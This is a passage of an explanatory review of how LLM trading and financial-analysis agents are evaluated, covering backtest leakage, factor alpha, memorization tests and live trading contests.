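If the reference list has four calls and a model makes five, three of which match, then P is 3/5, R is 3/4, and the model scores about 17.9 points. The formula penalises a missing call more than an unnecessary one.

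| Model | Kind | Original tasks | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Proprietary | 62.6 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Proprietary | 54.3 | 48.3 |
| ChatGPT-5 | Proprietary | 49.7 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | Open-weight | 41.5 | 35.2 |
| Grok-4-fast | Proprietary | 39.7 | 30.2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Proprietary | 34.8 | 29.7 |

Google's models account for most of the gap. The best open-weight model beat three of the six proprietary ones and scored within a point of ChatGPT-5 in the harder version. ChatGPT-5 and Grok-4-fast answered only some of the questions because of their owners' usage policies, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of the other models.

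The lead of 18 to 21 points over Qwen depends on the generation of models and on the task. Gemini 3 Flash, the winner here, dates from December 2025 and scored 42.6% on version 2 of Finance Agent, well below the newer GLM 5.3 at 55.8%. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from about the same time as Gemini 3 Flash, trailed it by only 7 points on Finance Agent, where models work mainly with text. Open-weight models may have been particularly weak at reading charts, but a fair test would require giving the same models both chart and text tasks.

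### Longer work and other harnesses

In *BIGFINANCEBENCH*, Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) look more closely at how agents reach their answers. Most of the team works at Rogo, which sells AI software to financial firms, and two members have since moved to OpenAI. In one of the 928 questions, a user who considers software development a real cost asks whether Dayforce, a software company, overstates its adjusted operating profit. The agent has to find the reported profit of $410.5 million, establish that it leaves out $90.1 million of development spending, and subtract that spending to get $320.4 million. Thirty checks cover these steps.

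The best of ten agents earned 58.8% of the points. The team calculates its error bars over questions, which is the more useful choice for comparing models. However, the question writers tested drafts on leading agents and aimed for questions those agents found difficult, which may have lowered those agents' scores relative to models released later.

Rankings can also change with the harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. *DeepFinance* (2026) reports on 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking that take a professional 27 hours on average. Each model ran in its own developer's harness. GPT-6 Astra came first, meeting 57.6% of the experts' criteria, although the top four entries were statistically tied. The same model ranks 31st on Finance Agent 2.1, where Vals AI supplies the harness. The tasks also differ, so the harness may not fully explain the gap. On the *DeepFinance*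 tasks, leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that should have changed a decision and then ignored it.

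## Trading backtests

An agent that finds the right figure helps an investor only if the figure leads to a better decision. A backtest is the cheapest way to test this. A program replays past prices and news day by day, and at each step the agent uses the data so far to decide what to buy and sell. The program fills the orders at historical prices, subtracts trading costs and carries the portfolio forward. It then reports the return, often with the drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) and the Sharpe ratio (the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns).

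Many published trading agents beat the market in backtests, but the return alone doesn't show whether skill was the reason. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, names four other possible reasons. The backtest may have given the agent news before it was published, or the language model may have learned what happened next from its training data. The gain may have come from a rise in the whole market or in the type of share the portfolio held. The agent may also have been lucky.

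### News from the future

Many backtests match each headline with prices from the same calendar date. American exchanges normally close at 16:00, and companies often publish their results soon afterwards. If a backtest matches a 16:05 headline with that day's closing price, an agent that trades at the close is using news published five minutes later.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule and 2026 headlines. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook. After a miss or a cut, it sells short, which is a bet that the price will fall. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date and traded from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade over 444 trades. When Wang made each headline available at its publication time and traded from the next market opening, it lost 6.7 basis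 points per trade over 458 trades.

The difference comes from 178 headlines published after the close, which a trader could not have read in time. Trades on them earned 103.0 basis points each on average when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 8.3 when it replayed them by publication time. If each headline led to one trade, the other 266 trades lost about 15 basis points each even with matching by date, so the late headlines produced all of the rule's apparent profit.

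The date error distorts a backtest most when the program also fills the order at the old closing price. Wang gave two language models the evening's headlines early but still filled their orders at the next opening. The models' returns did not measurably improve, because the price had already moved by then.

A backtest's code can also leak future information in other ways, so Wang tests each run for leaks. The test replays the model's recorded replies in copies of the market where everything after a chosen test day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, later information must have reached it. To check the test, Wang planted each of four kinds of leak in 12 runs. The test missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs when the test days were at fixed points in the period, because none of those points fell on a day when the agent made a decision. When the test days were moved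 to decision days, it caught all 48 leaks.

### Separating alpha from exposure

An investor can earn the market's return through a cheap index fund, and can buy funds that favour growth companies or recent winners. An agent deserves credit only for what it adds. Economists estimate that with a regression:

excess return = alpha + sum of (exposure × factor return) + error

Excess return is the return above that of Treasury bills. Each factor is the return on a simple portfolio that anyone could copy, such as the whole market, or growth shares minus the market. The regression finds the factor exposures that best fit the agent's daily returns, and alpha is the average return that those exposures do not explain.

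Suppose the market earned 10% above Treasury bills in a year and growth shares beat the market by 7%. An agent earned 14% above Treasury bills, so it beat the market by 4 points. Its exposure was 1.0 to the market and 0.5 to growth. The errors average out over the period, which leaves

14% = alpha + 1.0 × 10% + 0.5 × 7%

Of the agent's 4-point lead, 0.5 points are alpha. The other 3.5 came from favouring growth shares in a year when they did well. In a regression with the market as its only factor, nearly all 4 points would have appeared as alpha.

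Even the 0.5% could be luck. In Wang's study, the standard error of alpha for a single run of about a year is typically 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would need an alpha of about 14% a year to be distinguishable from luck, and very few professional investors could achieve that.

### What the agents earned in rta-bench-1

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three periods of the American stock market. Shares rose between January and November 2026, fell for much of 2022, and crashed and recovered in 2020. The agents choose among 56 large companies, hold at most ten at a time and make decisions after the market closes every fifth day. They see prices, technical indicators and up to three recent headlines per company. In "blind" runs, aliases replace the company names and day numbers replace the dates.

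Six models made 91 runs in all. These are their average returns in the blind runs, alongside those of a mechanical rule that follows price trends and an S&P 500 index fund.

| Model or strategy | Kind | 2026 (%) | 2022 (%) | 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proprietary | 8.1 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Proprietary | 7.8 | −3.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Proprietary | 7.2 | −5.3 | 16.9 |
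| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Proprietary | 6.3 | −8.4 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Proprietary | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open-weight | −0.6 | −1.6 | 10.6 |
| Trend-following rule | | 19.0 | −5.9 | 67.4 |
| S&P 500 fund | | 12.1 | −18.6 | 17.2 |

Every model beat the index fund in 2022, but low holdings of shares could explain this without any skill at avoiding losses. The agents held only 44% of their money in shares on an average day that year, and a portfolio half in Treasury bills loses about half as much as the market. The agents did not time the 2020 crash well. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, when most of the recovery had already happened.

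Wang's regression uses four factors: the market, company size, growth and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep rising). No run had a statistically significant alpha, the average return that these factors don't explain. In the median run, the factor exposures account for 78% of the sum of the absolute sizes of all parts of the return, including alpha.

Single runs are too short to reveal modest skill, so the average over all 91 runs is better evidence. The mean alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats combinations of model and period as independent although all six models traded in the same three markets. The agents showed no alpha even though the test favored them. Wang's 56 companies are today's largest, so the agents were choosing among stocks already known to have done well. Holding all 56 in equal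 amounts would have returned 40.1% in 2020.

The 9,101 individual trades support the same conclusion. Wang compared each one with the same trade in a random company from the same sector on the same day. The agents' trades ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from an agent without skill. All five models that traded actively preferred companies with good news, but Wang's news score had a correlation of 0.004 with returns over the next five days. When Wang removed the headlines, or gave each company another company's headlines, the agents' returns did not change measurably.

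### Two runs of the same model

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can trade differently each time it is tested on the same period. In rta-bench-1, the seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, fixes only the aliases and not the model's replies. Pairs of runs of the same model that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Reruns with the same seed differed from the originals by 5.4 points, although small changes to the code may explain part of that.

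GPT-5.6 Luna's six blind runs in 2026 returned between 1.5% and 16.1%, a wider spread than the 8.7 points between the best and worst models that year. Only the highest run beat the index fund, so a developer who published that run alone could truthfully report that the agent had beaten the market.

If returns follow a bell curve, an average difference of 5.2 points between runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points per run. With one run of each model, a gap between two models would have to exceed about 13 points to be clear evidence of a difference. With ten runs of each, about 4 points would be enough. More runs reduce only the random variation between runs, so the winner might still be a model whose trading style suited the particular year tested.

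### Twenty years and more companies

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem with FINSABER, a testing system that covers 2004 to 2024. Earlier tests were much narrower. For example, the developers of TradingAgents, a well-known system, evaluated it on three shares over three months.

FINSABER first repeats a favourable test of two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023, when the shares fell 20.5%. In the repeat, FinMem gained 19.9% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o. With either model, it did worse on Microsoft than simply holding the shares. The original work omitted details such as trading costs, so the repeat could not match it exactly. Even so, a result that falls from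 62% to 5% after a change of model and settings is too fragile to rely on.

Testing only Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft also introduces survivorship bias, since these companies are famous partly because their shares did well. FINSABER picks companies from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test window, including ones that later left the stock exchange. One version picks five at random each time, and another picks those with strong recent returns.

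| Strategy | Random picks: yearly return (%) | Random picks: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: yearly return (%) | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7 | 0.32 | 9.9 | 0.38 |
| ARIMA, a traditional statistical forecast | 6.9 | 0.26 | 13.3 | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 4.5 | 0.09 | 14.0 | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1 | −0.25 | 3.6 | 0.03 |

FinAgent had the highest return on recent winners, but its Sharpe ratio was low because its returns were very uneven. Its alpha there was 6.6% a year with a p-value of 0.35, so an agent with no skill would produce an alpha at least that far from zero about one time in three. Li and colleagues used the market as their only factor, so some of that 6.6% may be the return from holding recent winners, which a momentum factor would have removed.

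FINSABER concludes that the agents are too cautious when markets rise and too aggressive when they fall. Wang's results support the first part. There is much less evidence for the second, because FINSABER counts a year as a bear market only if the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%, and 2008 is the only year in the period that qualifies. Wang's agents were cautious in 2022, when the index also fell.

FINSABER does not prevent the models from using memorized information about the test period. Li and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since memorization should have helped the agents and they still lost to buy-and-hold. This is a good argument for a negative result, but it would not support a positive one, because memorization might explain why an agent beat buy-and-hold.

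### Hiding names and dates in KTD-Fin

One way to keep a model from relying on memory in a backtest is to disguise the market data. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. Its benchmark, KTD-Fin, replaces each company's code with an alias such as "asset_0006" and each date with a day number. When the agent requests data through a tool, the software converts the alias to the real code, fetches the data and disguises it again before returning it. Returns and volatility are unchanged, so the agent loses no information about how prices behaved.

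The agents get data on prices and trading volume but no news or company accounts, which makes it easy to spot when they draw on memory. When one model, Step-3.5-Flash, could see real stock codes, it recommended Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader", which it could not have learned from prices. When the codes were disguised, it cited only returns, volatility and rankings. In another test, it received a list of companies but no market data. It traded when the codes were real and stayed in cash when they were disguised.

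Zhu and colleagues then asked ten models to identify the disguised companies and approximate dates, giving each model the same 200 samples of what an agent sees. No model named the right company on its first guess more than 3.0% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. With five guesses, the best rate was 10.2%, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. No model got both the company and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases.

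The disguise hides companies better than the time period. GLM-5.1 placed 45.7% of the samples within 90 days of the true date, compared with 24.7% for random guessing. The index rose 24% between early September and mid-November 2024, so an agent that recognised that autumn could profit without identifying any company. GLM-5.1 lost money, so there is no sign that it did this.

The main test covered January 2024 to April 2026 and included ten models. Zhu and colleagues calculated each portfolio's exposures to nine styles, such as momentum and volatility, from the shares it held each day, rather than estimating them from its returns. "Selection alpha" is the part of the return that the market and these styles do not explain. The paper does not say which models are open-weight, so the table uses other researchers' classifications of each model or, for GLM-5.1, of the versions before and after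 it.

| Model | Kind | Total return (%) | Selection alpha (points) | Yearly turnover (times the portfolio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Not stated | 85.3 | −0.7 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 61.3 | −14.9 | 14 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | Proprietary | 61.0 | −4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Proprietary | 58.8 | 0.2 | 32 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Not stated | 56.3 | −7.4 | 44 |
| CSI300 index | | 36.9 | | 0 |
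| Step-3.5-Flash | Not stated | 21.9 | −13.7 | 25 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Proprietary | 8.3 | −38.5 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open-weight | 1.4 | −43.0 | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | −3.6 | −61.9 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Open-weight | −24.2 | −77.8 | 85 |

Half the models beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive selection alpha, and it was just 0.2 points over more than two years. The rest of the winners' returns came from the market and from investment styles that did well. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error for selection alpha, so the order of the top few models means little. GPT-5.5's figures suggest large differences between runs. Its median return was 61.3%, which requires daily returns that add up to at least 48%, but its average daily returns across runs add up to only 36.9%. At least one run probably did much worse than the median.

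Eighteen conventional machine-learning models, trained on price data up to 2022, traded under the same rules. Fourteen beat the index, which shows that it was not hard to beat over these years. The best gained 86.6% with a drawdown of 7.4%, while Qwen3.6-Plus gained almost as much with a drawdown of 24.5%. The paper does not report selection alpha for the conventional models, so their gains may also come from the investment styles they followed.

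Most of the researchers have ties to StepFun, the developer of Step-3.5-Flash. That model underperformed the index, so there is little reason to suspect that they designed the test to favor it.

### Detecting memory with Llama 3.3 70B

A disguise also removes information that an investor would legitimately use. Another approach leaves the names in and measures how much the model remembers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given date. The model received only the name, ticker and date, and could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every possible word, and the researchers read off those probabilities:

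lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

Values range from near 0, for little confidence in the outcome, to near 1, for high confidence. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day its shares soared after news of a government loan, Llama assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

According to Meta, Llama's training data end in December 2023. The average propensity reached 0.88 for dates in 2020, but the maximum for 2024 was below 0.0001 across 7,806 queries. Such a sudden drop is hard to explain unless the model memorized its training data.

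Gao and colleagues next tested whether that memory affects forecasts. They showed Llama 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 and asked whether each was good, neutral or bad for the share price. Moving up one step, for example from neutral to good, went with a higher return on the next day. The increase, in percentage points, was

0.141 + 0.162 × lookahead propensity

The forecast was therefore worth 0.141 points where the model showed no recall of the outcome and 0.303 points where it had full confidence in the outcome. In a second experiment, Llama forecast companies' investment spending from earnings calls, and the pattern was similar but weaker.

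Memory is probably the cause of the stronger forecasts, but the days a model remembers best also tend to be days of heavy coverage and large price movements, when a good headline may be worth more anyway. Gao and colleagues point out that the extra effect loses statistical significance in 2024, but that would be expected under either explanation, because the propensity varied too little that year for its effect to be measured. Llama's headline forecasts still worked in 2024, when one step was worth 0.436 points, so memory does not account for all of their success.

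A model may also have memorized what happened in a period without using it. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022, and its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements, compared with 0.25 for dates after its training cutoff. But when the model also had market data, adding real company names did not improve its forecasts. In trading, agents given real names differed mainly in holding more shares.

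Gao and colleagues chose an open-weight model so that anyone could download the same version and repeat the work. Their test does not require open weights, since the major paid interfaces also provide probabilities for the most likely words. Developers of proprietary models also publish training cutoffs. For either kind of model, a sharp fall in the propensity at the stated cutoff is good evidence that the cutoff is correct.

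Open weights make it easier to go further and reduce the effect of the memory. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, describe a method called FinCAD, which runs the model twice for every word. One run includes the financial data, and the other asks the model to rely on memory alone. FinCAD then combines the scores that the two runs give each possible word:

adjusted score = (1 + s) × score with data − s × score from memory

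The strength of the adjustment, s, varies with how much the model seems to remember about that company and date. Suppose s is 0.5. With the data, "buy" scores 2.0 and "hold" scores 1.8, so the model would normally choose "buy". From memory alone, "buy" scores 3.0 and "hold" scores 1.0. After the adjustment, "buy" scores 1.5 and "hold" scores 2.2, so the model chooses "hold". The adjustment requires scores for the whole vocabulary at every step, but a paid interface may return only a few.

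In tests on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, FinCAD cut simulated returns for 2010 to 2020, in one case by an average of 67.1%. For the three larger models, results for 2025 hardly changed. One would expect this if the method removes memory and leaves other abilities alone, but a fall in returns doesn't prove that memory had produced them.

The simplest safeguard is to test only on dates after every model's training cutoff. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with American shares in March and April 2026, which limited the test to 44 trading days. Live trading avoids the cutoff problem altogether, but a live test cannot be repeated under the same market conditions.

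### Open-weight and proprietary models as traders

These backtests are better at exposing weak claims about trading skill than at comparing models. The only open-weight model Wang tested, Llama 3.2 3B, is far smaller than current leading models. It made between 1 and 20 trades per run and usually bought one share and held it, so its results don't show what larger open-weight models could do. FINSABER ran its two agents only on OpenAI's models.

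KTD-Fin is more informative, and its results look bad for open-weight models. The three models that other researchers classify as open-weight took the last three places for both return and selection alpha. They also traded heavily, as did Gemini-3.1-Pro, the proprietary model just above them. KTD-Fin charges 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales. If buying and selling were about equal, these four models paid between 7% and 10% of their portfolio in trading costs every year, compared with about 1.4% for GPT-5.5. Telling the models to trade less might have narrowed the gap considerably, but the researchers did not test this. The results are also weak evidence about open-weight models in general, because they cover only three, all of which traded heavily.

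OpenPM's results show no such divide. In its daily test, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 13.7%, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 9.7% and GPT-5 gained 4.2%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 5.8%. GPT-5 came first in another test, in which each model chose a portfolio once and held it for the whole period. Cai and colleagues ran each model only once in the daily test, and all the portfolios in the other test started on the same date. They describe the returns as upper bounds and do not claim to have proven alpha.

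None of these studies tests FinGPT, whose forecasting tool did no better than guessing in Djagba and Odinakachukwu's re-test. More importantly, no proprietary general model has shown reliable alpha in these tests, so a bank has no evidence from them that paying for one would help it pick shares.

### Agents that carry out someone else's rules

Wang replies that trading agents can still be useful if people supply the strategy and the model carries it out. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna was told to keep at least 30% of its money in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or risky. The share of its money in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 points. The drawdown shrank by 9.4 points, and the return did not measurably change.

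OpenPM also supports the idea. It limited each portfolio to 20 companies, with at most 10% in any one company, and all 90 portfolios that the models proposed obeyed both limits.

However, Luna appears to have held more cash than Wang's rule required. Its share in stocks fell by an average of 30.3 percentage points, but even an agent with all its money in stocks would need to sell only 30 points' worth to hold 30% in cash, and the rule did not apply on calm days. When Wang asked for 30% in cash at all times, the share in stocks fell by 36.7 points. Holding the extra cash would reduce returns in a rising market, and a few lines of ordinary code would have hit the target exactly.

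Cai and colleagues use such code themselves. A language model turns a client's description, such as "a cautious retiree", into numerical limits, and a conventional program then enforces them. In 37 of the 90 portfolios, the program also had to cut positions that were too large for the market to absorb easily, a limit the models had no access to.

A language model is more useful when the rule depends on reading, such as an instruction to sell if a company discloses a fraud investigation. Without a rule to follow, Wang's agents did not react to bad news. After a bad headline, they sold 31.4% of the shares they held, compared with 31.2% when the headlines were hidden. Wang also tested a rule that allowed purchases only when both the price trend and the news were positive, which cut Luna's allocation to stocks by 26.3 percentage points. But the agent's instructions already included a news score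 for each company, so a conventional program could have applied that rule too.

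## Live trading and records of systems in use

In a live test, models decide what to buy and sell as prices and news arrive, so they can't use information from the future. But nobody can rerun the test under the same market conditions to see how much of the result was luck, and a model released a month later has to be tested under different ones.

Most live tests also last only a few weeks, which is far too short to measure alpha reliably. The standard error of alpha is typically 7.2 percentage points for Wang's one-year runs, and it shrinks only with the square root of the test's length. An agent with a true alpha of 5% a year would need about eight years of trading before its expected result was two standard errors above zero.

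Some live tests use real money, while others use paper trading, which records imaginary trades at live prices. Paper trading is cheaper and safer, but it usually records every order as if it went through at the displayed price.

### Alpha Arena's first season

Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, gave six models $10,000 each in real money. From 18 October to 3 November 2025, the models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that track the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. Traders can bet on a rise or a fall and use leverage, or borrowing, to enlarge the bet. With 20-fold leverage, a $1,000 stake supports a $20,000 position, so a price move of about 5% in the wrong direction would lose the whole stake. The exchange liquidates, or closes, the position before that happens.

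In Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received the same instructions and the same kinds of numerical data on six cryptocurrencies every two to three minutes, but no news. It could buy, sell short, hold or close a position, and nobody intervened.

One of Nof1's examples shows how much a single trade could matter. On 19 October, with about $10,260 in its account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000, a position worth 6.5 times the account. It set an automatic sale at $111,000 to take a profit and another at $106,361 to limit a loss. Bitcoin reached the higher price 16 hours later. The rise of less than 3% earned Claude about $1,840 before fees, while a fall to the lower price would have cost it about $1,030.

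Two news reports give different closing balances for the four models that lost money.

| Model | Kind | Balance according to Protos ($) | Balance according to ForkLog ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | Proprietary | 12,232 | 12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | 10,489 | 10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Proprietary | 6,919 | 5,799 |
| Grok 4 | Proprietary | 5,469 | 4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 4,329 | 5,445 |
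| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 3,733 | 4,126 |

The first column is based on the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, and the second comes from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The two columns agree on first, second and last place but put Grok and Gemini in opposite order. Nof1 chose the exchange, Hyperliquid, partly because outsiders can verify trades there, so someone could check which order is correct.

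Both winners are Chinese, but Qwen3-Max was proprietary. Epoch AI lists its successor, Qwen3.7-Max, as available only through an interface, which also counts against Tong and colleagues' classification of Qwen3.7-Max as open-weight. DeepSeek was therefore the only open-weight entrant. If the finishing order had been random, it would have come first or second one time in three.

The result also depended on the closing date. Protos reports that Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek had both roughly doubled their money by 27 October. A week later, DeepSeek had lost nearly all of that gain. First and second place were $1,743 apart, which is less than the difference between the two possible outcomes of Claude's bitcoin trade.

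Nof1 warns against using one season to name the best trading model, and says that rankings changed between its trial runs. Small changes in wording also mattered. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order despite a note explaining the order. The models' trading habits varied less between runs than their returns did. Qwen consistently took the largest positions and reported the most confidence, while Claude rarely bet that prices would fall. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, almost a quarter of its loss.

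### Later seasons and other arenas

Nof1 held a second round, Season 1.5, in late 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares and the Nasdaq 100 index. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes four parallel contests. One had no extra constraints, one enforced strict limits on losses, one showed each model the other models' standings, and one allowed maximum leverage. Each model had $10,000 per contest, for a total of $320,000.

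The models lost about a third of their money, and only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 did best. Sina reports that it returned 34.6% in the contest where models could see their rivals' standings and 12.1% across all four contests. If the second figure is a simple average, Grok earned about 4.6% per contest in the other three, so its best result is a weak basis for predicting its returns. In the contest that Grok won, it made 158 trades while Qwen made 1,418.

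Neither report gives separate results for open-weight entrants such as Kimi K2, so this round doesn't add to the comparison with proprietary models. It does show that first-season results predict the next season poorly. Qwen traded only 43 times in the first season, then became one of the most active traders when the market and rules changed.

Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026. SUI Group, which invested $3 million in Nof1, says Nof1 will develop its own models for that season and later launch a consumer trading platform. Nof1 had no model of its own in the earlier contests. In Season 2 it would be both organiser and contestant, so its results would need outside checks.

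ThinkAdvisor also cites the blog Flat Circle, which counted 11 public contests in which AI models trade. Every contest had at least one model that made money, but the median model was profitable in only two. A developer can therefore usually find a contest with a profitable model to advertise.

The public contests may understate what language models can do in trading. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, argues that the same agents should do better inside a leading hedge fund, which has private research and faster trading. Alexander Izydorczyk of NX1 Capital adds that anyone whose agent worked would keep quiet about it. Both arguments are reasonable, but they only explain why evidence of success might be missing.

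### LiveTradeBench and the index

A longer and much larger test, *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), had 21 models trade with simulated money for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model received prices, news and its current holdings, and decided how to divide its money among the stocks of 15 large American companies and cash. In a separate test, the models bet on ten Polymarket questions, such as whether the United States would enter a recession in 2025. A Polymarket contract pays out if the chosen answer proves right, so its price works as an estimate of that answer's probability.

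Averaging the published returns by kind of model gives this comparison.

| Kind | Models | Mean return on shares (%) | Range on shares (%) | Mean return on Polymarket (%) | Models with a gain on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 12 | 3.9 | 1.95 to 6.25 | −20.8 | 2 |
| General open-weight | 9 | 3.3 | 1.78 to 5.15 | −23.8 | 2 |

The gap of about half a percentage point on shares is no larger than its standard error, even if the models' results are treated as independent. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on shares, at 6.25%. The best open-weight model was Qwen2.5-72B, which beat both versions of the newer Qwen3-235B. Models that did better on shares did not generally do better on Polymarket, where GPT-4.1 lost 33.7%.

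The S&P 500 rose by about 5% between the first and last day. Only GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3 clearly beat it, and the average model earned 3.6%. Keeping 10 to 20% of a portfolio in cash would have lowered its return by at most about one percentage point, so cash explains only part of the shortfall. Because the models could buy only 15 companies, an equal investment in each of them would be a better benchmark than the index.

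Even these returns are probably too high, because LiveTradeBench doesn't deduct trading costs when an agent changes its holdings.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the models' daily decisions were better than guesses by replacing each day's portfolio with the one the model had held several days earlier. If the daily decisions were useful, the old ones should earn less. On Polymarket, the old decisions earned about 2 points less. On shares, a two-day delay raised returns by only 0.03%. Longer delays did reduce returns on shares, but the published formula also drops days from both ends of the test as the delay grows. With a delay of 16 days, it covers only 18 days of trading. In a rising market, a shorter period alone would lower the return, so the test is weak evidence of skill with shares.

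*CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) combined a year-long backtest of five models with four weeks of live paper trading through a broker. This study did include realistic trading costs, and its agents also did not clearly beat the index, though they beat defensive portfolios. In both the backtest and the paper trading, the agents' purchases often did not follow their own written analysis. A bank that plans to approve trades by reading the model's reasons may therefore approve trades that those reasons do not support.

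The choice of model may also matter less than the system built around it. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, which runs agents continuously on live share and cryptocurrency markets. Its main finding, as Qu and Chen summarise it, is that results varied more with the agent's design than with the language model inside it. Like LiveTradeBench, Agent Market Arena leaves out transaction costs, which would penalise designs that trade often.

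### LiveOption

Options are harder to trade than shares because profit depends on the size and timing of a price move as well as its direction. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, and a put option gives the right to sell. Buyers who correctly expect a rise can still lose everything they paid for a call if the rise is too small or comes too late.

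*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight and two proprietary models on three tasks. Despite the name, the published runs are backtests on market data from 2025. Some of the models may have learned about 2025 in training, which should have helped them.

In the first task, the models added options to a portfolio of shares, either to protect it against a fall or to earn income by selling calls. Protection reduced the return for every model, by an average of 7.3 points for the open-weight models and 9.9 for the proprietary ones. Some loss of return is normal because protection is a form of insurance, and seven of the eight models did reduce the portfolio's largest fall. Selling calls lowered the return by about 4.5 points for both groups. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash both raised the return, by 0.34 points, and reduced the largest fall. Each average covers only five assets.

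The second task was to trade around companies' earnings announcements. The median trade lost money for all eight models. GPT-5.6-Terra had a positive mean return of 0.40%, but its median was −0.68%, so a few large wins produced the gain. Luo and colleagues then compared all 28 pairs of models. If all the models were equally good, one or two pairs would look significantly different by chance. After Holm's correction for this, the only significant difference was between GPT-5.6-Terra and the open-weight MiniMax-M3. GPT-5.6-Terra did better by 2.22 percentage points, the widest gap in the group, with an adjusted p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The other proprietary model, Gemini 3 Flash, did not differ significantly from any open-weight model.

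The third task used options that expire on the day of the trade. Again, every model's median return was negative. Three models had slightly positive mean returns, but only with an unrealistically low trading cost of $0.0001 per contract. These gains disappeared when Luo and colleagues used a cost of $0.0050, half the typical gap between buying and selling prices.

### Two fleets of trading agents

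Contests follow a handful of agents for a few weeks. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes thousands of agents that customers set up themselves. The paper is not independent, because all its authors belong to DX Research Group, the laboratory that built both systems it describes, and they controlled the data, the analysis and the product. But it is unusually frank, reporting that the agents lost money and that the laboratory withdrew three of its earlier findings.

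| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in all, about 100 active at a time |
| Model | Qwen3-235B, open-weight | Mostly Qwen3.7-Plus, reached through an interface |
| Market | 12 "memecoins", cryptocurrencies based on jokes | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Money | Real | Mostly paper, with some real accounts |
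| Logged activity | 7.5 million model calls, about 300,000 actions on the blockchain | 231,638 decision rounds, 14,596 completed orders |

In both systems, a customer wrote a strategy in plain language and set five sliders, including ones for risk, trade size and trading frequency. The logs cover the models' inputs and outputs, the orders, and the customers' settings at the time. DXAP also recorded account values every two and a half minutes.

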